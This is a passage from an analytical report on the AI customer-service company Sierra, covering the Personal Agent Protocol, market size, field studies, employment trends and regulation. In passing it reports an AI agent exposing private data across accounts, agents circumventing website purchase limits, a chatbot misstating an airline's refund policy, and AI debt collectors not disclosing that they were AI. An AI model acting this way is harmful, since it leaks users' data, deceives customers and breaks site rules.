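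The more practical concern is that Google could learn about Sierra's business through GV's stake. Investors normally see a company's revenue, margins and largest contracts, which would be useful to Google's sales staff. Venture funds owned by large companies usually keep such information from their parent companies, since founders would otherwise refuse their money. Sierra, whose founders both worked at Google, evidently considered the risk acceptable.

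### Agents that work for the consumer

So far, customers have dealt with companies' agents themselves. A personal agent works for the customer and could contact a company on their behalf to return a jacket, rebook a flight or complain about a bill.

Consumer Reports' *Designing AI Agents That Work for You, Part 1* distinguishes between "one-sided" contact, in which a consumer's agent uses a company's ordinary email, chat or phone line, and contact through a channel that the company has set up for agents. Consumer Reports expected its own agent to begin with one-sided contact, because many companies would not have a channel for agents.

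Many websites block such agents. *Meta discusses protocols for agentic commerce* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the reasons: agents might look for security weaknesses, get around purchase limits or overload a site. An agent can reload a page 500 times a minute to be first in line for a new product, which a person can't do. If the site doesn't block it, the agent often signs in with the user's password and can then do anything the user can.

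On 6 October 2026, Sierra and Meta announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", an open standard meant to give companies and consumers something between these extremes. Their first partners were Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, as Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, reported. The example on the Personal Agent Protocol website is a jacket that isn't warm enough, and the return would go roughly like this:

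1. The shop publishes a small file at a fixed address on its website. The file lists the shop's sign-in service and the ways in which an agent can reach it.
2. The personal agent reads the file and starts a session as a guest. It can ask the shop's own agent about the returns policy without revealing who the customer is.
3. To look at the order, the agent needs permission. The customer signs in on the shop's own page and chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes, or both. The sign-in uses OAuth, an established standard for giving one program limited access to an account without sharing the password.
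4. The personal agent arranges the return with the shop's agent. Each side discloses whether a person or an AI is speaking.
5. The permission lasts until the customer or the shop withdraws it.

The shop also decides which personal agents to admit, and whether they use its website, its own agent or an API, which lets programs exchange data directly. A hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest signs in, and require the guest's approval for a booking.

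These controls are still fairly coarse. A customer who lets an agent make changes so it can return a jacket may also be letting it change the delivery address, unless the shop prevents this. Shops can also choose to let the agent log in with a password, as many agents do today. Although the protocol limits what an agent can do at a company, it doesn't limit how the agent later uses the information it gets there.

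Employees worried that Muse, Meta's own personal agent, was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). If Muse read one customer's order with permission and then mentioned it to another customer, the shop's sign-in page would not prevent the leak.

The protocol has spread quickly, at least nominally. *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (Lane, 2026) notes that it went through four drafts in a month. Version 1.0 came out in November. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, reports that all Shopify stores publish the file automatically, that Muse checks for it on every site it visits, and that the protocol has more than 100 design partners.

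The same post describes a check of three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury on 17 November. All four still published version 0.4, which doesn't work with agents that support only version 1.0. Shopify can probably fix this for all its stores at once, but the number of files is a poor measure of how many purchases or returns agents complete. Signed approvals and payments tied to them were still listed as future features.

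Sierra also has competition in setting the standard. Decagon launched its own protocol, PACT, on the same day to address the same problem of consent, according to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), a comparison of agent protocols. Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and Worldpay support Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which proves an agent's identity to a shop. In June, Visa connected its system to ChatGPT so that agents could buy from about 175 million merchants. Stripe and Shopify have joined both Visa's protocol and Sierra's, so their support for Sierra's doesn't mean they expect it to become the standard.

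OpenAI was not among the partners named in October. Sierra launched its standard with one of OpenAI's main competitors, while OpenAI's product was already using Visa's. The two protocols do partly different jobs and could work together, but Taylor would also have to be careful about this subject in OpenAI's boardroom.

The Personal Agent Protocol is free to use, so Sierra won't earn licence fees from it. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, argues that the money in open standards goes to whoever controls things around them, such as default permissions and session records. Most people accept the defaults, and a company that sees sessions at many businesses learns about demand that no single business can see. Neely also points out that the protocol doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake.

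Consumers' personal agents would benefit Sierra mainly by giving its own agents more work. Asking a question takes a consumer almost no effort when a personal agent does it, so companies might receive many more questions. If a shop's contacts rose from one million to two million a year and Sierra's agent resolved 80% of the additional ones at $1.50 each, Sierra would earn another $1.2 million a year. The shop would probably object to paying that much for questions customers didn't ask before, and demand a lower price.

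A company could also avoid the fee by letting personal agents use an API. A personal agent that can look up a delivery date directly doesn't need to ask Sierra's agent. Simple requests would be the easiest to move, leaving Sierra with disputes and exceptions that are harder to resolve but worth more to the client. Sierra can make sure that a company's own agent remains an option by helping to write the standard, but each company will decide how much work to give that agent.

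## Whether customer service spending will move from people to software

The size of the market for Sierra and its rivals also depends on how much work companies give to AI agents. Taylor estimated yearly customer service spending at $400 billion and said most of it was shifting to AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Veteran Raises $950 Million for AI Customer Service Agents*. The $400 billion figure is plausible, but most of that spending probably won't move to software even if most of the work does.

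### Where the $400 billion comes from

Taylor does not seem to have explained how he arrived at the figure, and Quartz reported it without a source. Two older estimates are close to it. Everest Group's *The Future of CX* (2022) put the world market at $350 billion to $370 billion in 2022, after growth of about 1.7% a year since 2016. PwC (2023) estimated the market at $353 billion and expected it to grow 3.7% a year from 2021 to 2025. At those growth rates, the two estimates would reach about $385 billion and $423 billion in 2026, assuming PwC's figure was for 2021.

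The $400 billion figure seems roughly consistent with the number of contact centre workers, which Gartner (2022), a business research firm, estimated at 17 million worldwide. It works out to about $23,500 per worker, including buildings and software as well as pay, which seems reasonable because many of them work in countries with low wages.

Companies spend about 69% of Everest's total on their own service departments and 31% on outside suppliers. To win the larger share, Sierra has to persuade companies to reduce or reassign their own staff, which is usually harder than replacing a supplier.

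Contrary Research puts labour at 60% to 80% of a contact centre's operating costs, which would be $240 billion to $320 billion of the $400 billion. Gartner's figure of "up to 95%" is a maximum, so Contrary's range is probably a better guide to the average.

Gartner also predicted in 2022 that conversational AI would cut contact centre labour costs by $80 billion in 2026. That is a quarter to a third of the estimated wage bill, and the evidence on jobs suggests the forecast was much too high.

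### Why replaced wages don't become equal software revenue

If a software agent does $10 of work for $2, the customer saves $8 and the market shrinks by four fifths. Sierra's discount may be larger, since Asplund estimates that it costs about 10% as much as human staff. The table shows how much of the $400 billion software sellers would receive at different prices.

| Spending that agents replace | Price is 20% of the human cost | Price is 10% | Price is 1% |
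|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion (10%) | $8 billion | $4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| $120 billion (30%) | $24 billion | $12 billion | $1.2 billion |
| $200 billion (50%) | $40 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion |

The last column is based on Taylor's hope that language models could make a call a hundred times cheaper. If competition forced sellers to pass all of that saving on to customers, software could replace all $400 billion of spending and sellers would receive only $4 billion. Under the assumptions used earlier, the May investors need $4.8 billion in revenue from Sierra alone. They are therefore betting that the cost of a call will fall much further than its price.

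Lower prices could bring more calls. If the price of a conversation fell from $10 to $2, companies would have to buy five times as many to spend as much as before. Some increase is likely, because people put off calling when they expect to wait, but few people want to contact their insurer five times as often.

New uses are more promising. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied a large online retailer that had not been answering shoppers' questions about its own products because its staff dealt mainly with problems after a sale. For two months in 2023, the retailer randomly assigned two thirds of 44,614 shoppers with questions to a chatbot built on a language model. The rest saw a message saying that no customer service was available. Sales were 16.3% higher in the chatbot group.

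The chatbot replaced nobody, so all the money spent on it was new. But shoppers in the experiment spent only $1.86 each on average, so the chatbot added roughly $0.27 in sales per shopper. A retailer would not pay Sierra's estimated $1.50 for that. An airline or a mortgage lender could earn far more from one extra sale, so new uses will probably add most to Sierra's revenue where each sale is large.

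### Cheaper people are also competition

Taylor's estimate of $10 to $20 for a call applies to relatively expensive staff. Gartner (2026) predicts that a resolution by generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, which is more than many offshore workers charge for consumer service. Gartner expects this because data centre costs are rising, AI sellers will need to make a profit, and harder tasks use more computing.

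The comparison with offshore staff is realistic. The Philippine contact centre industry took in about $20,200 per worker in 2025. Assuming each worker works 1,800 hours a year and handles four cases an hour, that is about $11 an hour, or $2.80 per case. Sierra's $1.50 is still cheaper, but the saving is $1.30 rather than $10.

Gartner's forecast of rising costs is more doubtful. Competition and cheaper models could lower prices instead, and Gartner's 2022 forecast for the same industry was inaccurate. Still, if the price did rise to $3, many companies would have little reason to move offshore work to software.

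AI can also make offshore staff more useful. Fang and colleagues describe an experiment in which the same retailer gave English-speaking staff in the Philippines live chat translation. The retailer's own analysts found that customer satisfaction rose by 5.2%. Native speakers in each market would have cost about three times as much. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. Some of the money that leaves service departments in rich countries may therefore go to lower-paid staff abroad rather than to software.

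### What the employment figures measure

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, put worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, after 62 quarters without a year-over-year fall. Revelio, a workforce data company, estimates employment largely from online professional profiles, which may cover some countries and workers better than others.

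The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but other causes could have contributed. PwC noted in 2023 that the outsourcing industry was still benefiting from extra demand after the pandemic, so the peak may have been unusually high.

Revelio's comparison with other office work is better evidence. In middle-income countries, call centre employment moved in line with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT launched, then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slowdown would have affected both. But the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes specific to call centres, such as better websites.

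The Philippine industry association, by contrast, reported that the number of full-time employees rose from 1.62 million in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, and it expected 1.73 million in 2026 (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). Its president said the growth countered the idea that AI displaces jobs.

The count also includes business process work such as accounting and human resources, so call centre jobs could have fallen while the total rose. The association also has an interest in reassuring clients and recruits. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist JC Punongbayan, points out that companies might have hired even more people without automation.

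The two sources are compatible because the Philippines could be winning a larger share of a shrinking industry. If the world had 17 million contact centre workers at the peak, a 5.3% fall is about 900,000 jobs, or 15 times the Philippine gain in 2025. Revenue in the Philippines grew by 6.9%, faster than employment, which could mean that workers became more productive or clients paid higher prices.

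In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the customer service workers who changed jobs went into other service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher.

Asking employers directly about AI avoids some of these problems. Gartner's *Over 50% of Customer Service Organizations Will Double Their Technology Spend* (2026) reports that 20% of 321 service leaders surveyed in October 2025 said they had reduced staff because of AI. Emily Potosky, a Gartner analyst, said companies were cutting staff to pay for AI, not because it was ready to take over.

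Gartner expects more than half of service departments to double their technology spending by 2028 without an equivalent cut in staff. This would help Sierra for a while, since it could grow without waiting for clients to lay anyone off. But clients that spend more on software and the same on people will eventually want savings.

### Field studies of AI that helps staff

Experiments inside companies give clearer evidence, because researchers can compare similar workers with and without AI. The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2025), covers 5,172 support workers at one company, which introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. The assistant suggested replies, and the workers decided whether to use them.

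Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced workers gained the most, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that the suggestions helped them work more like the best staff. Keegan, in *Finally, hard data on a real-world AI business use case*, also reports fewer angry customers.

A company with a fixed number of cases could use the 15% productivity gain to employ 13% fewer people (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15). A $10 case would then cost about $8.70 in labour. Sierra's Live Assist provides this kind of help. Because a seller can't charge more than the $1.30 such a tool saves per case, the software market for it is much smaller than the market for agents that handle the whole case.

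The same review describes a telemarketing experiment with 40 salespeople and 3,144 customers, in which AI did the first part of the work and passed the rest to people. Less skilled salespeople became slower, because the AI had filtered out uninterested customers and left them with harder conversations. A similar effect in customer service would reduce the savings from an AI agent. If the AI agent solves the easiest 70% of calls, the other 30% are likely to take longer than the old average, and a company may need better-paid people to answer them.

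### Field studies of AI that answers customers itself

There is much less evidence on AI that replaces the service worker. The closest test to Sierra's business took place in August 2024 at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 chats handled by 647 service workers on its Taobao marketplace.

Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent that answered some of their customers' standard questions. These workers answered all other questions themselves. They could take over a chat from the agent at any time, and a monitoring program alerted them when a chat was going badly. The other 345 workers handled every chat without the agent.

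| Measure | Chats suitable for the agent | Other chats |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 16.8% shorter | 1.8% shorter |
| Customers who came back within seven days | No significant change | No significant change |
| Customer rating out of five | 0.412 points lower | 0.091 points higher |

Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem after chatting with the agent than after chatting with a person. They gave the agent lower ratings, although only 17% of all chats were rated. Workers had more attention for difficult chats, which became slightly faster and earned better ratings.

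The agent completed only 35% of its chats without human help. In another 44%, the monitoring program found that the agent couldn't handle the problem. In almost 9% it detected a frustrated or doubtful customer, and in 12% the worker stepped in first. Under Sierra's usual terms, a seller would have earned a fee for about a third of all the chats.

The effect of handing a chat to a person depended on when it happened. Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one from the group without the agent. When the agent reached a technical limit, the chat took 19% longer, but the customer was about as satisfied. When the handoff happened because the customer was already frustrated, the chat took 41% longer, the rating fell by 0.928 points, and repeat contacts rose by 6 percentage points. Workers also put less effort into these chats. These results are less certain than the main comparison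 because they rely on matching, and frustrated customers may have been harder to please from the start.

Alibaba saved very little labour in the trial. Only 5.8% of chats were suitable for the agent, so at a 35% completion rate it could have replaced people in about 2% of all chats. Workers also received the same piece-rate pay for suitable chats whether they or the agent answered. The agent was only about three months old, and models have improved greatly since 2024. A modern agent could probably complete a far larger share, but no comparable trial of one seems to have been published.

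Two experiments on debt collection calls, which are similar to customer service calls but less friendly, had different results on how well AI does. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found AI callers much less effective than people at getting borrowers to repay. A year later, borrowers whom AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the late payment than those called only by people. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports that AI collected 49% to 94% more than people when it showed an emotion that suited the situation. Borrowers in that experiment did not know they were dealing with AI, and companies can no longer count on customers not knowing everywhere they operate.

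### What customers say and what they do

Surveys usually find that customers would rather deal with a person. In a Gartner survey of 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. More than half said they would consider switching to a competitor if they learned a company was going to use it. Gartner sells advice to service departments, and most respondents had probably never used an agent built on a good language model.

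A 2025 survey by Qualtrics, which sells software for collecting customers' opinions, covered more than 20,000 people in 14 countries. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said they had got no benefit from it. That was almost four times the rate for AI in general, but about four in five had some benefit.

The wording of the first survey matters. A person who prefers that companies not use AI is probably imagining an employee who answers immediately. The real alternative is often a queue. Suppose that an agent answers at once, takes four minutes and solves 70% of problems, while a person takes six minutes. Callers whom the agent can't help then have to wait for a person:

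- **With a 20-minute queue:** going straight to a person takes 26 minutes. Starting with the agent takes 4 + 0.30 × 26 = 11.8 minutes on average.
- **With no queue:** a person takes 6 minutes. Starting with the agent takes 4 + 0.30 × 6 = 5.8 minutes, so the caller gains almost nothing.

If the agent solved only half the problems, callers who could reach a person without waiting would be better off doing so. A company can therefore increase use of its agent by employing too few people to answer the phone. High use of an agent is weak evidence that customers like it unless they could also reach a person quickly.

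Behaviour in the experiments fits this. The shoppers Fang and colleagues studied bought more with a chatbot when the alternative was no service at all, and did not return more of what they bought. Alibaba's customers, who would otherwise have dealt with a person, rated the AI agent lower than human staff, even though it solved their problems about as often. Customers will probably accept AI agents most readily where service is already bad.

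### Companies that cut staff and then changed course

The most familiar example is the payments company Klarna, which said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time service workers. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that concentrating on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. But it kept the assistant, and later that year it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million. Klarna seems to have corrected its plan while keeping most of the savings.

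Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a clearer mistake in July 2025, when it announced 45 job cuts, saying a new voice bot had reduced calls. The union replied that calls were increasing and that managers had to answer phones. The bank withdrew the cuts in August and apologised. But it also ended an arrangement with offshore contractors after an AI rollout, eliminating hundreds of jobs, according to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. Those cuts attracted less attention because the bank did not employ the workers directly and so did not have to announce formal layoffs.

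Salesforce made much larger cuts. Benioff said in September 2025 that it had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 with the help of its own AI agents, and had moved some of those workers to other jobs. Salesforce sells these agents, so it had a reason to present the change as a success.

These cases can't show how often companies regret such cuts, because the press covers a bank that has to apologise but not one that quietly stops replacing people who leave. Many contact centres lose over 20% of their staff each year, so they can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone.

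### Rules on disclosure, access to a person and false statements

The European Union has the broadest disclosure rule. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has required that people be told when they are talking directly to an AI system, unless this is obvious. A narrower California law from 2019 forbids companies to mislead customers into thinking an online bot is human in order to sell them something. The United States has no general federal rule for companies that answer calls with AI.

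Telling callers that they are talking to software costs almost nothing. It reduces the savings only if callers then ask for a person, and the effect depends on whether the company has to provide one.

Spain has gone further with a customer service law passed in December 2025. It requires large companies to let customers speak to a person on request, generally within three minutes, and bars them from relying on automated service alone. Companies have until late December 2026 to comply. Gartner expects such rules to increase the number of contacts human agents handle by 30% by 2028.

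The retailer from the earlier comparison with Fin, which pays Sierra $1.50 per resolution and spends $12 in staff time on each remaining call, shows what that would mean:

1. Without any agent, its million calls a year cost $12 million. With the agent they cost $4.65 million, a saving of $7.35 million.
2. If the number of calls that reach a person rises by 30%, from 300,000 to 390,000, the total cost is 610,000 × $1.50 + 390,000 × $12 = about $5.6 million.
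3. The saving falls to $6.4 million, or by 13%. Sierra's fees also fall by 13%, from $1.05 million to $915,000.

In this example, a right to reach a person would therefore preserve most of the saving. The three-minute limit could cost more, because the company would need enough staff for its busiest hours and would pay some of them to sit idle at other times.

In the United States, the proposed Keep Call Centers in America Act would require companies to disclose any use of AI at the start of a call and to transfer callers to a person in the country if they ask. It would also require companies to notify the government before moving call centre work abroad, and take federal grants and contracts away from those that move it. HCAMag reports that the bill was still in committee in mid-2026. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January.

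The bill's right to a transfer would send more calls to expensive American staff, but its limits on offshoring could push companies towards software such as Sierra's by removing the cheapest human alternative. The Federal Communications Commission has made its own proposals to bring call centre work back to the United States. The Straits Times notes that even the prospect of such rules may lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines.

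Companies face a stricter rule when they place the calls. In 2024 the commission decided that an AI-generated voice counts as an artificial voice under the federal law on telephone marketing, so a company generally needs a person's consent before calling them with one. The rule limits AI agents that phone people to sell mortgages or keep subscribers, but not those that answer customers' calls.

The best-known ruling on false statements by a chatbot involves Air Canada. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, although the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.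 The decision does not bind other courts.

For cheap purchases, this kind of liability hardly affects the savings. If one conversation in 1,000 led to a $650 payment, the average cost would be $0.65 per conversation, against the retailer's saving of $7.35. If an insurer's software wrongly promised $50,000 of cover at the same rate, the average cost would be $50 per conversation, and the insurer would be better off using people. The legal risk is therefore greatest in insurance and lending, where Sierra's investors hope it will earn its highest fees. Sierra's contract with each client would determine which of them pays.
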